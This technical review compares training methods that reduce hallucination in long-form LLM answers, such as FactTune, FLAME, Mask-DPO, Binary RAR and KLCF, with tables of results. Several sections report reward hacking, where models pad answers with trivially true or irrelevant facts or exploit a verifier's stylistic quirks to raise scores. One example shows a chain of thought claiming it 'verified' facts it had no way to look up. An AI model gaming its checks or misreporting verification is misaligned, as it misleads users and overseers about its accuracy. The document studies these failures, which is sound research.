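Checking claims is slow when a model answers from memory, but preference training works well here because the verifier can check all the claims before training starts. The published gains vary widely. FactTune, an early method, raised the factual precision of biographies by 19 to 24 points over its supervised stage. FactAlign raised precision on broader questions by 2 to 7 points and made the answers more detailed. FLAME's biographies were more precise than those from standard training but slightly less precise than those from its own supervised stage.

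### Ranking a model's own answers

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced FactTune. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and FActScore rates each one. Any two answers with different scores form a DPO pair, so ten biographies of one person yield up to 45 pairs. The supervised stage before DPO uses all the sampled answers.

Tian and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on each of two tasks, writing biographies and answering questions about medical conditions. The test covered 59 people and 50 conditions that were not in the training data. They also tried a variant that needs no outside evidence. It turns each claim into a question, samples 20 answers from a language model, and scores the claim by the share of answers that match the most common one. The table gives factual precision in percent, with the average numbers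 of correct and incorrect facts per answer in parentheses.

| Model and task | Supervised stage | FactTune, FActScore labels | FactTune, confidence labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 56.8 (13.8 / 12.2) | 81.2 (14.8 / 3.8) | 78.3 (10.6 / 2.9) |
| Llama-1, medical | 63.0 (10.8 / 6.3) | 70.7 (10.9 / 4.5) | 64.2 (12.3 / 6.9) |
| Llama-2, biographies | 70.1 (12.2 / 5.2) | 89.5 (17.1 / 2.0) | 84.6 (11.3 / 2.1) |
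| Llama-2, medical | 63.5 (11.8 / 6.8) | 78.3 (12.5 / 3.5) | 70.4 (11.4 / 4.8) |

With FActScore labels, the number of correct facts rose in all four cases, so the models did not become more precise by giving less information. Training on the confidence labels removed some detail, especially in Llama-1's biographies.

FActScore both labeled the training pairs and scored the test, so the middle column is weak evidence by itself. Training on the confidence labels, which didn't use FActScore's verdicts, still raised precision by 14.5 points on Llama-2's biographies. Tian and colleagues also hired people to check the Llama-1 models' answers against Wikipedia. These raters measured a gain of 26 points on biographies, close to FActScore's 25, but only 18 points on medical questions, compared with FActScore's 27.

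Tian and colleagues did not test overall helpfulness, but they noticed that the trained models wrote in a flatter style and sometimes put the events in a biography in an odd order. GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers less conversational than the supervised model's for 78% of 40 Llama-1 questions and 66% of 32 Llama-2 questions. The gains in precision were smaller when training started from Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had already trained on human preferences. Training raised that model's precision from 74.8 to 83.1 on biographies and from 63.6 to 68.2 on medical questions.

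### Why better answers can be worse training data

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 7B retrieved passages to help it write more factual biographies, then trained the model on those biographies. The training made the model less factual.

The pretrained model had a FActScore of 39.1 when it answered from memory and 55.4 with retrieved Wikipedia passages. It scored 35.7 after fine-tuning on the answers written with passages and 37.9 after fine-tuning on the answers written from memory. DPO that preferred the answers written with passages over those written from memory lowered the score further, to 23.5, with an average of 35 errors per biography. DPO on pairs of answers from memory, ranked by FActScore, raised the score to 41.6.

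The likely reason is that the retrieved passages contain facts the model never learned. Training on answers that use those facts teaches it to write specific details whether or not it knows them, so it invents them at test time, when it doesn't have the passages.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (*Mask-DPO*, 2025) saw the same effect with Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge questions. When they added a reference document to the prompt for the preferred answers only, the model's score fell from 49.2 before training to 39.4 after. A model trained with the same method on answers that were all sampled without documents scored 77.5.

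### Precision and helpfulness in one model

FactTune optimizes one task at a time, but a chat model has to handle many, such as writing stories, giving advice and solving equations. Ordinary preference training for helpfulness favors long, detailed answers, which tend to contain more errors. Lin and colleagues designed FLAME to improve factual precision within this general training, using Llama-2 70B.

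FLAME first prompts a model to decide whether each instruction needs factual knowledge. In the supervised stage, it uses human-written answers as targets for instructions that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. About a third of the 3,200 instructions do need factual knowledge. For each of these, FLAME uses ten answers sampled from the pretrained model itself, which is prompted with five similar instructions and their human answers to show the expected format.

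The DPO stage uses two kinds of preference pairs. The supervised model grades its own answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the best and worst answers form a helpfulness pair. For fact-seeking instructions, a separate verifier also pairs the answers with the highest and lowest factual precision. Such a pair is discarded if its answers differ by more than 0.5 in helpfulness, so that training doesn't favor a more precise answer that is much less helpful.

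This verifier used two small Llama models, one to split answers into claims and one to check the claims against ten Wikipedia passages. Its ranking of answers by number of errors had a correlation of only 0.34 with the ranking from human annotations (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement). The factuality test was FActScore, which also relies on Wikipedia, used without its usual penalty for very short answers. The helpfulness test was Alpaca Eval, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares two models' answers to 805 instructions.

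| Training | Biographies, FActScore | Correct / wrong facts per biography | Fact-seeking Alpaca Eval prompts, FActScore | FAVA prompts, FActScore | Win rate against standard SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 27.1% |
| Standard SFT + DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 50.0% |
| Factuality-aware SFT | 49.5 | 19.9 / 19.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 | 29.1% |
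| Factuality-aware SFT + standard DPO | 46.3 | 24.0 / 28.7 | 43.9 | 55.0 | 50.4% |
| FLAME (both stages factuality-aware) | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7 | 58.9 | 51.2% |

(SFT, supervised fine-tuning, is the supervised stage. FAVA is a set of 141 knowledge-intensive prompts from several sources.)

FLAME raised the score on biographies from 42.3 with standard training to 47.9. Most of this 5.6-point gain came from the supervised stage, since factuality-aware SFT followed by standard DPO already scored 46.3. Preference pairs ranked by factual precision added the other 1.6 points.

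FLAME is also less precise on biographies than its own supervised stage, scoring 1.6 points below that stage's 49.5. The DPO stage added six correct facts and nine wrong ones to the average biography, so about 40% of the added facts were correct. But it made the model far more helpful, raising its win rate against the standard model from 29% to 51%.

FLAME did better on the other two test sets. It beat its supervised stage by 7.3 points on the fact-seeking prompts from Alpaca Eval and by 4.7 on FAVA. The factual pairs improved its scores over standard DPO by 4.8 and 3.9 points, respectively. Biographies of obscure people may be a hard case, because adding detail to them mostly requires facts the model doesn't have.

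Lin and colleagues also ran DPO from the standard supervised model with only the factual pairs. The biography score rose to 47.1, but the win rate was 40.8%. Adding the helpfulness pairs raised the win rate to 51.7% and lowered the biography score to 44.9. In the second run, biographies were about 7% shorter than after standard DPO, while Alpaca Eval answers overall stayed the same length, so the shortening was mostly confined to fact-seeking prompts.

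Lin and colleagues tried to improve the verifier by having the model remove sentences that make no claim, such as "Of course", from factual answers before checking the answers. The biography score fell from 45.0 to 42.9, probably because the filter made too many mistakes.

### Rewarding detail along with precision

Ranking pairs by precision does not reward a model for including more facts. *FactAlign* changes the target to F1@100, which also rewards supported detail, and applies KTO to answers labeled good or bad.

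Its training verifier follows SAFE, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and up to two Wikipedia searches per claim. An answer is labeled good if its F1@100 is above 0.75. Even an answer with no errors needs more than 60 supported claims to be labeled good, and one with a precision of 0.8 needs about 71. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model averaged about 52 before preference training, so training on this label favors longer answers.

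KTO then compares the current model with a frozen reference copy. For an answer y to a prompt x,

r = log p(y | x) under the current model − log p(y | x) under the reference model

and z₀ is the average drift of the current model from the reference. Training increases σ(β(r − z₀)) for good answers and σ(β(z₀ − r)) for bad ones, where σ is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how sharply it responds. The current model becomes more likely to write the good answers and less likely to write the bad ones, but the S-shape limits how much any one answer can contribute.

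The sentence-level version, fKTO, applies the same formula to each sentence, given the prompt and the sentences before it. A sentence counts as good only if the evidence supports every claim in it. If a sentence in a generally good answer gives a bridge's correct location but the wrong opening date, the response-level loss makes that sentence more likely and the sentence-level loss makes it less likely. The total loss gives the sentence-level loss twice the weight of the response-level loss.

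To keep the training stable, the factual data is mixed with UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference data, and training runs in three rounds. After each round, the updated model writes new answers for the verifier to label. The factual data covers 38 topics, with 30 new prompts per topic in each round.

The test used LongFact prompts held out from training, each with an added request for as much detail as possible. Scoring followed SAFE with the same Wikipedia retriever, so the test verifier closely resembled the one that labeled the training data. MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10, measured helpfulness. The claim counts below are estimates calculated from the average number of claims and the average precision.

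| Starting model | F1@100 | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, after supervised stage | 61.7 → 86.5 | 77.4 → 79.6 | 52 → 108 | 15 → 28 | 4.41 → 5.70 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 66.9 → 82.3 | 74.4 → 78.3 | 61 → 84 | 21 → 23 | 6.58 → 6.63 |
| Llama 3 8B Chat | 80.0 → 87.3 | 71.9 → 78.5 | 87 → 104 | 34 → 29 | 7.38 → 7.44 |

Gemma's large gain in F1@100 came almost entirely from longer answers. The model made twice as many claims at nearly the same precision, so it also made almost twice as many unsupported ones. Only Llama 3 made fewer unsupported claims after training, although its gain in F1@100 was the smallest of the three. Its answers already contained close to 100 supported claims, so it had less to gain from adding more.

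Readers who want thorough answers would probably welcome the change in Gemma, but those who have to check every statement would have more errors to find. Amatya and colleagues retrained both FLAME and FactAlign but did not fully reproduce the results of either.

The ablations, all on Gemma, each remove one part of the method. They ran for only one round, so their baseline is the complete method's score after one round, 77.1, not its final score of 86.5.

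| Version of the training | F1@100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 61.7 | 77.4 |
| Complete method, three rounds | 86.5 | 79.6 |
| Complete method, one round | 77.1 | 78.4 |
| One round without the sentence-level loss | 73.1 | 73.3 |
| One round without the factual data | 68.9 | 69.9 |
| One round without the general data | 61.3 | 65.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 68.3 | 77.9 |

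General preference data, which needs no claim verification, raised F1@100 by 7 points over the supervised stage but lowered precision by more than 7. Adding the factual data raised both by about 8 points, which returned precision to its supervised-stage level. That gain is the best estimate of what the verifier's labels contributed in the first round.

Without the general data, the model overfitted and often repeated itself. The sentence-level loss improved precision by 5 points and F1@100 by 4. The second and third rounds added 9 points of F1@100 but only 1 of precision, so resampling mostly made the answers longer. More passes over the same stored answers made the model worse, which suggests that the labels quickly become outdated.

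Varying the proportions of answers labeled by precision and by recall produced models that ranged from giving short, accurate answers to giving long, less accurate ones.

### Training only on the right sentences

DPO has the same problem with mixed answers that fKTO addresses. It makes false sentences in the preferred answer more likely and true sentences in the rejected answer less likely. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its sentences, so Gu and colleagues' Mask-DPO leaves those sentences out and counts only the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

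The labels came from ANAH-v2, a model trained to detect hallucinated sentences. For each of about 8,000 questions, it scored 32 answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and the best and worst answers formed a preference pair. Gu and colleagues tested the trained model on 177 new questions with both ANAH-v2 and FActScore, and on 183 biographies with FActScore alone. For comparison, they also trained the same base model with FactTune.

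| Llama 3.1 8B | New questions, ANAH-v2 | New questions, FActScore | Biographies, FActScore | Correct / incorrect facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.2 | 19.4 | 30.3 | 16.8 / 31.6 |
| FactTune | 56.8 | 22.7 | 38.0 | 15.9 / 24.0 |
| DPO without the mask | 68.4 | 23.4 | – | – |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5 | 25.6 | 39.4 | 12.2 / 15.2 |

The gain on the new questions is 28 points according to ANAH-v2, the verifier used in training, and 6 according to FActScore. ANAH-v2 scores sentences and FActScore scores claims, so the scales differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model partly learned to score well on ANAH-v2 rather than to be more accurate. Gu and colleagues concede that the improvement is somewhat exaggerated for this reason. The benefit of the mask also shrinks, from 9 points on ANAH-v2 to 2 on FActScore.

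The biographies' factual precision rose by 9 points, but they also became much shorter. The average number of facts per biography fell from 48 to 27, and the number of correct facts fell by more than a quarter. Mask-DPO was 1.4 points more precise than FactTune but produced about four fewer correct facts per biography.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that most training with retrieval-based factuality checks focuses on precision and neglects recall, which makes models overly conservative. The argument fits Mask-DPO's biography results, even though Mask-DPO's labels came from a different kind of verifier. It fits Tian and colleagues' original results less well, since the number of correct facts increased. Using F1@100 as the training target pushes models to be less conservative.

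Gu and colleagues did not test helpfulness directly. They report that the trained model's text was more predictable to GPT-2, but predictability is a poor measure of whether answers are useful. Scores on other skills were mixed. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 84.9 to 86.2, while accuracy on the harder MATH benchmark fell from 52.7 to 47.7.

### Reasoning models

Models that write out a long chain of thought can also fail by finding the right answer while thinking and then dropping it. *MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this without checking claims, so its results serve mainly as a comparison.

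Qwen3-8B answered short questions with its thinking mode on and off, and an answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the reference answer. A chain of thought counted as good if the model was right only with thinking on, and bad if it was right only with thinking off. Language models then labeled each segment of the reasoning with one or two of 15 moves, such as retrieval, backtracking or self-verification.

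The training loss is KTO with a weight on each segment. If a move from retrieval to synthesis has a probability of 0.12 in the good chains and 0.08 in all chains, that segment gets a weight of 1.5. Segments typical of good reasoning therefore count for more when the model learns from good chains. The weights can't go above 2.7 or below 0.37.

VeriScore, which was not used in training, scored answers to 250 LongFact prompts. The table gives F1@K, with the average number of claims in parentheses.

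| Model | Before training | Supervised training | Plain KTO | MR-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1 (16) | 85.0 (13) | 80.7 (15) | 83.3 (19) |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.1 (19) | 80.9 (18) | 80.9 (19) | 81.4 (20) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.9 (5) | 62.1 (16) | 62.0 (16) | 64.3 (15) |

MR-Align beat the untrained models by 1 to 9 points. It beat supervised training on the same data by 0.5 and 2.2 points on two models, but scored 1.7 points below it on Qwen3-8B. Answers did not get shorter. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o rated 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers as informative after MR-Align training, up from 81% before training. Supervised training also reached 94%.

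Giving the untrained Qwen3-8B five web search snippets per question raised its F1@K to 89.1, higher than any of these training methods achieved without search.

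## What did reinforcement learning on checked claims gain in long answers?

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a verifier fast enough to score new answers throughout training, whereas in preference training the claims can be checked in advance. Three teams have published ways to verify answers during RL when the model writes from memory. In their own tests, the factual precision of biographies rose by 14 to 30 points, with little or no loss of supported claims. When a fourth team tested two of the three rewards on five models, average precision rose or fell by less than 3 points.

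### A reward with three terms

On six benchmarks of long factual answers, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 10 points lower on precision than its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B scored 13 points lower than Qwen 2.5 32B. Chen and colleagues suspected that earlier RL had focused on mathematics and coding and neglected facts, so they trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to reason about factual questions without a search tool.

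For an answer with S supported claims out of T, the reward is

r = S/(T + 1) + λ_len · log(1 + S) + λ_llm · judge

An answer that breaks the required format gets −1 instead.

The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims. It also gives answers with more claims a higher score when precision is equal. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 gets 0.73, and one with 16 out of 20 gets 0.76. This effect is weak, though, and a short, safe answer with four supported claims out of four still scores higher than both, at 0.80.

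The second term, scaled by the weight λ_len, rewards detail directly, but because of the logarithm each further claim adds less. With λ_len at 0.01, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.007 to the reward, roughly as much as a 0.7-point gain in precision. At 0.1, it adds about as much as a 7-point gain.

The judge term is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the untrained Llama, and 0 otherwise. The judge, which is also the untrained Llama, writes its own answer before comparing the two. With λ_llm set to 0.1, winning the comparison adds as much reward as 10 points of precision.

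Neither of the first two terms measures relevance, so without a judge the model can collect reward for supported claims that don't answer the question. In an early run, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

The first two terms require a verdict on every claim in every sampled answer, so the team needed its faster, parallel version of VeriScore. This version extracts claims from all the sentences in one batch and verifies all the claims in another. Both steps use eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B running on 32 GPUs. The original software, which the team kept for the final evaluation, instead uses two models that VeriScore's developers fine-tuned.

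Llama 4 wrote the 7,000 training questions, modelling them on examples from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and from the part of LongFact not used for testing. The team had first tried to pick fact-seeking questions out of WildChat, but a language model could not sort them reliably. The supervised stage used 3,000 of the synthetic questions and RL used the other 4,000.

### How much came from RL?

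In the table, precision is a percentage and detail level is the number of supported claims per answer. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's, so 50% means no change in helpfulness. AlpacaFact consists of fact-seeking user instructions, and the two "Hard" sets contain prompts chosen because models tend to get them wrong.

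| Benchmark | Precision, untrained | Supervised stage | Supervised + DPO | Supervised + RL | Supported claims, untrained → RL | Win rate after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25.9 | 36.5 | 46.6 | 47.1 | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2 | 70.1 | 79.2 | 79.7 | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| LongFact | 60.0 | 75.1 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3 | 62.1 | 70.5 | 70.3 | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
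| Factory-Hard | 22.2 | 26.6 | 50.9 | 54.8 | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3 | 65.1 | 79.7 | 77.1 | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
| Average | 45.0 | 55.9 | 67.8 | 68.1 | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% |

Precision on biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half of the claims were still unsupported. On average, precision rose by 23.1 points, with 10.9 from the supervised stage and 12.2 from RL. The supervised stage also cut the average number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5, but RL then raised it above 23.5. Compared with the untrained model, the number of supported claims more than doubled on Factory-Hard but hardly changed on LongFact and FAVA.

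DPO was almost as precise as RL overall and slightly more precise on three of the six benchmarks. RL gave more detailed answers (29.0 supported claims against 25.7) and had a higher win rate (54.4% against 37.8%). However, the DPO pairs were ranked by precision alone, while the RL reward included the judge, so the comparison changes both the training algorithm and the reward.

The ablations help to separate the two. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

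| Reward | λ_len | λ_llm | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision + detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision + judge (main model) | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
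| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

RL that rewarded only precision beat DPO by about 2 points of precision, 4 supported claims and 6 points of win rate. Adding the judge raised the win rate by another 11 points but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The judge therefore accounts for about two-thirds of RL's advantage in helpfulness.

Chen and colleagues warn that a model trained on precision alone will write shorter answers. In this ablation, that model wrote more supported claims than the untrained model, but its answers had problems with relevance. Adding the detail term without the judge made relevance worse. The resulting model had the highest precision in the table and more supported claims than the main model, so anyone choosing by VeriScore alone would have picked it, but GPT-4o rated its answers lowest. The team found that it had padded its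 answers with true but general statements that had little to do with the question.

The main model's reward has no detail term, so its extra detail came from the precision and judge terms. Adding one, with λ_len set to 0.1, produced 15 more supported claims per answer and 6 more unsupported ones. About seven in ten of the added claims had support, close to the main model's usual rate, so the extra detail mainly reduced relevance, and the win rate fell to 45.7%.

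In one published example about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, the untrained model invented a founder, an exact founding date in 1738 and a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model gave the year as 1736, named no founder, and said only that the emergency department was one of the city's busiest. It also added the street address. In its chain of thought, it wrote that it had "verified" some of these details, although it had no way to look anything up.

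The win rate is moderately good evidence, because different models judged the answers in training (an 8-billion-parameter Llama) and in the test (GPT-4o). No people rated the answers, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the cost. They also acknowledge that the model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks.

### All-or-nothing credit

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a separate team (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) blames this kind of gaming on graded scores, because a model that can earn partial credit can raise its score by changing its style instead of removing its errors. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the whole answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

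For each question, taken from WildChat, they searched Google in advance using the reference answer and stored up to ten web pages. During training, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant chunks of those pages, and Qwen3-32B reads the chunks and the answer together in a single pass. It doesn't split the answer into claims, which makes the reward two to four times faster to compute than a VeriScore reward.

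VeriScore counts a claim against the model if the search results don't settle it, but Binary RAR doesn't. Binary RAR therefore doesn't penalize true but obscure statements, or invented ones that no stored page addresses. It also gives full credit to an answer of "I don't know".

Training samples eight answers to each question. This team's version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of the eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing answer gets about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

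All-or-nothing credit also favours shorter answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of not being contradicted, an answer with 30 claims passes 21% of the time and one with 14 claims passes 49% of the time. Training has to limit this effect with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In one ablation with a penalty weight of 0.001, the model earned the reward by giving brief, uninformative answers, and tripling the weight fixed the problem.

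The hallucination rate below is the percentage of claims without support, or 100 minus factual precision. WildHallucinations contains questions about people, places and other subjects, many of them rare. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to rate general chat answers. The last column averages their scores with those from eight other tests of instruction-following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

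| Qwen3-8B | Hallucination rate, biographies | Hallucination rate, WildHallucinations | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.2 | 47.6 | 54.7 | 18.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised training | 75.3 | 46.5 | 55.7 | 17.4 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.0 | 18.3 | 61.2 |
| RL, quality judge only | 80.4 | 50.3 | 55.0 | 18.0 | 60.6 |
| RL, graded VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 14.9 | 59.6 |
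| RL, Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 53.9 | 17.9 | 62.2 |

Binary RAR cut the hallucination rate on biographies by 30 points, and the graded reward cut it by 24.5. On WildHallucinations the two performed about equally. The difference was clearer with the smaller Qwen3-4B, whose average rate over both sets fell from 66.2% to 37.7% with the binary reward and to 46.9% with the graded one. RL that rewarded general quality without fact-checking increased hallucination.

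These results are partly independent of the training verifier. In the test, GPT-4.1 extracted the claims and GPT-4.1 mini checked whether retrieved passages supported them, so both the models and the standard of proof differed from those used in training.

The biographies became much shorter. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly everything the model dropped was unsupported. Mask-DPO shortened the biographies by a similar amount but lost more than a quarter of the correct claims.

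On PopQA, a set of short factual questions about more and less famous entities, the model learned to say it didn't know. It did so on 55% of the questions, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required a guess, its accuracy was the same as before training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

### Is the binary reward better than a graded one?

With the graded reward, scores fell mainly on the two chat tests. AlpacaEval fell by 12.5 points and Arena-Hard by 3.8, while the other eight scores fell by less than half a point on average. Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking. They found that the model trained on VeriScore added irrelevant facts and shifted to high-level statements that were trivially true.

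The other Chen team's judge term is meant to prevent that failure, but the graded baseline here apparently didn't have one and, as described, rewards VeriScore precision alone. The ablation on Llama had already shown that such a reward lowers helpfulness and that a judge restores it. The graded run also stopped after 1,000 steps because its skill scores were deteriorating, while the others typically ran for 2,000. So the comparison shows that Binary RAR beats a graded reward without a relevance check, which is a weaker baseline than the version with a judge.

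The team also tried three rewards that lie between the two designs:

- VeriScore turned into a pass or fail at 0.5 still reacted to style and lowered general quality.
- The share of claims that no document contradicts led the model to write true statements of less relevance, and AlpacaEval fell.
- A rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier that Binary RAR uses let the model exploit the verifier's taste for certain styles.

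The first of these isn't quite all-or-nothing, since an answer can pass with half its claims unsupported. Together, the variants suggest that Binary RAR gets its results by judging the answer as a whole and giving no credit if it contains a single error. Helpfulness fell when only one of these features was used.

### A checklist in place of a search

Binary RAR still needs a large model to read documents for every answer. Li and colleagues moved the evidence out of the training loop. Their method, the Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning Framework (KLCF), is meant to make a model state more facts within its knowledge and fewer outside it.

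Before training, the base model answers each question eight times. One model extracts the claims and another checks them against a copy of Wikipedia, marking each as supported, refuted or undecided. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become a checklist for that question. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the average question yielded about 38 supported claims and a checklist of 11. The supported and refuted claims also train a truthfulness reward model, which learns to score a claim between 0 and 1 without seeing evidence.

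During RL, a small model compares each new answer with the checklist and labels every item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it, or missing from it. The main part of the reward has three components:

- checklist recall, the consistent items divided by all items
- checklist precision, the consistent items divided by the consistent and contradicted ones
- truthfulness, the average score that the reward model gives to the answer's claims

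The best weights were a quarter for recall, a quarter for precision and a half for truthfulness. Suppose an answer agrees with 6 of 11 items, contradicts 2 and omits 3, and its claims have an average truthfulness score of 0.7. Its recall is 6/11, or 0.55, its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and the weighted sum is 0.67. The reward also includes smaller terms for general quality, format and length.

Because every checklist item came from the base model's own answers, the training requires only facts the model has already produced. This avoids the problem Lin and colleagues had with FLAME, where training on retrieved facts taught the model to make up facts. The drawback is that the model can't learn anything new, and the training may reinforce errors that the Wikipedia check misses.

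The table gives precision and recall separately, in percent, for Qwen2.5-14B. Training started from the pretrained model in the upper group and from a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 answers in the lower group. Recall reaches its maximum at 32 supported claims on LongWiki, a set of questions built from Wikipedia articles, and at 64 on the other two question sets.

| Model | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | Factory precision | Factory recall |
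|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, ten examples in the prompt | 43.5 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 61.4 | 30.2 | 23.9 |
| + RL on FActScore | 47.3 | 53.2 | 69.0 | 63.4 | 31.8 | 25.3 |
| + KLCF | 55.2 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 77.6 | 35.0 | 29.6 |
| Fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 answers | 53.2 | 50.3 | 76.0 | 40.3 | 28.6 | 13.8 |
| + DPO with KLCF's reward | 58.4 | 50.5 | 77.9 | 43.2 | 31.2 | 15.7 |
| + RL on FActScore | 64.7 | 47.2 | 78.0 | 40.6 | 35.1 | 14.3 |
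| + RL on FActScore and number of claims | 56.8 | 61.6 | 75.7 | 65.2 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| + KLCF | 59.7 | 66.3 | 78.3 | 66.8 | 38.3 | 22.1 |

KLCF improved both precision and recall on all three benchmarks, from either starting point. When training started from the pretrained model, the gain was mostly in precision on LongWiki (almost 12 points, against 2 in recall) and mostly in recall on LongFact (16 points, against 2 in precision). On biographies, which Li and colleagues scored only for precision, FActScore rose from 46.8 to 61.2.

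In the lower group, RL on FActScore alone raised LongWiki precision by 11.5 points but lowered recall by 3. Adding the number of claims to that reward removed most of KLCF's advantage, leaving it 4 points ahead in F1@K on LongWiki, less than 1 point ahead on LongFact, and slightly behind on Factory. KLCF's answers still won more often in GPT-4.1's comparisons, and KLCF needed no searches during training.

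The DPO row gives a cleaner comparison of algorithms than the Llama experiment, because DPO and RL used the same factual rewards. On LongFact, precision was almost identical (77.9 and 78.3), but recall was 43.2 with DPO and 66.8 with RL. In both experiments, RL's advantage over DPO was mostly that its answers gave more detail.

Changing the reward weights makes the model more thorough or more cautious. With only the checklist rewards, LongWiki recall was 67.8 and precision was 42.4, slightly below its level before training. With only the truthfulness reward, precision was 72.4 and recall was 36.9. This second model also had the highest FActScore, 69.6 against 61.2 for the recommended weights, but GPT-4.1 preferred its LongFact answers to the pretrained model's only 37% of the time.

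The recommended version had a 94.6% win rate on LongFact, but this is less impressive than it looks because its opponent was a pretrained model that had never been trained to hold a conversation. When Li and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a finished chat model, the win rate was still 97.6%. In that experiment, LongFact recall rose from 41.2 to 68.6, while precision rose only from 78.8 to 80.8. GPT-4.1, which was told to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, was therefore mostly comparing longer answers with shorter ones.

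KLCF's reward took 2 seconds per answer to compute when run in parallel, compared with 11 for VeriScore or FActScore. Preparation took about 20 hours. In the tests, Qwen2.5-72B checked claims largely against Wikipedia, which was also the source of the checklist labels. KLCF's precision gains have therefore not been tested against a very different body of evidence.

### Rerunning both rewards on five models

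*Only Say What You Know* compared a graded VeriScore reward with Binary RAR. The graded reward included the detail and judge terms, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one on Qwen3-8B. But both rewards were baselines for a competing method, and researchers usually tune baselines less than their own method. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, with GPT-5 running VeriScore.

| Starting model | Precision, untrained | Precision, graded | Precision, binary | Recall, untrained | Recall, graded | Recall, binary |
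|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 79.4 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 63.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 81.0 |

The rerun did not reproduce the gains originally reported for either reward. The Llama models gained 10 to 13 points of recall with flat or lower precision, and the Qwen models hardly changed. With Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies fell from 30.7 to 29.6, whereas the original experiment found a 30-point rise. With the graded reward, Llama-3.1-8B's score on biographies rose from 41.4 to 44.2, compared with 25.9 to 47.1 originally. Part of the difference in the Llama results may come from the starting point, because the Llama models in the rerun had first been fine-tuned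 to reason.

The two rewards also performed almost equally, with average F1 scores less than 0.7 points apart on every model. The case for all-or-nothing credit is therefore much weaker once the graded reward has a judge, although the rerun is a poor test of the difference between the rewards because neither achieved much in it.

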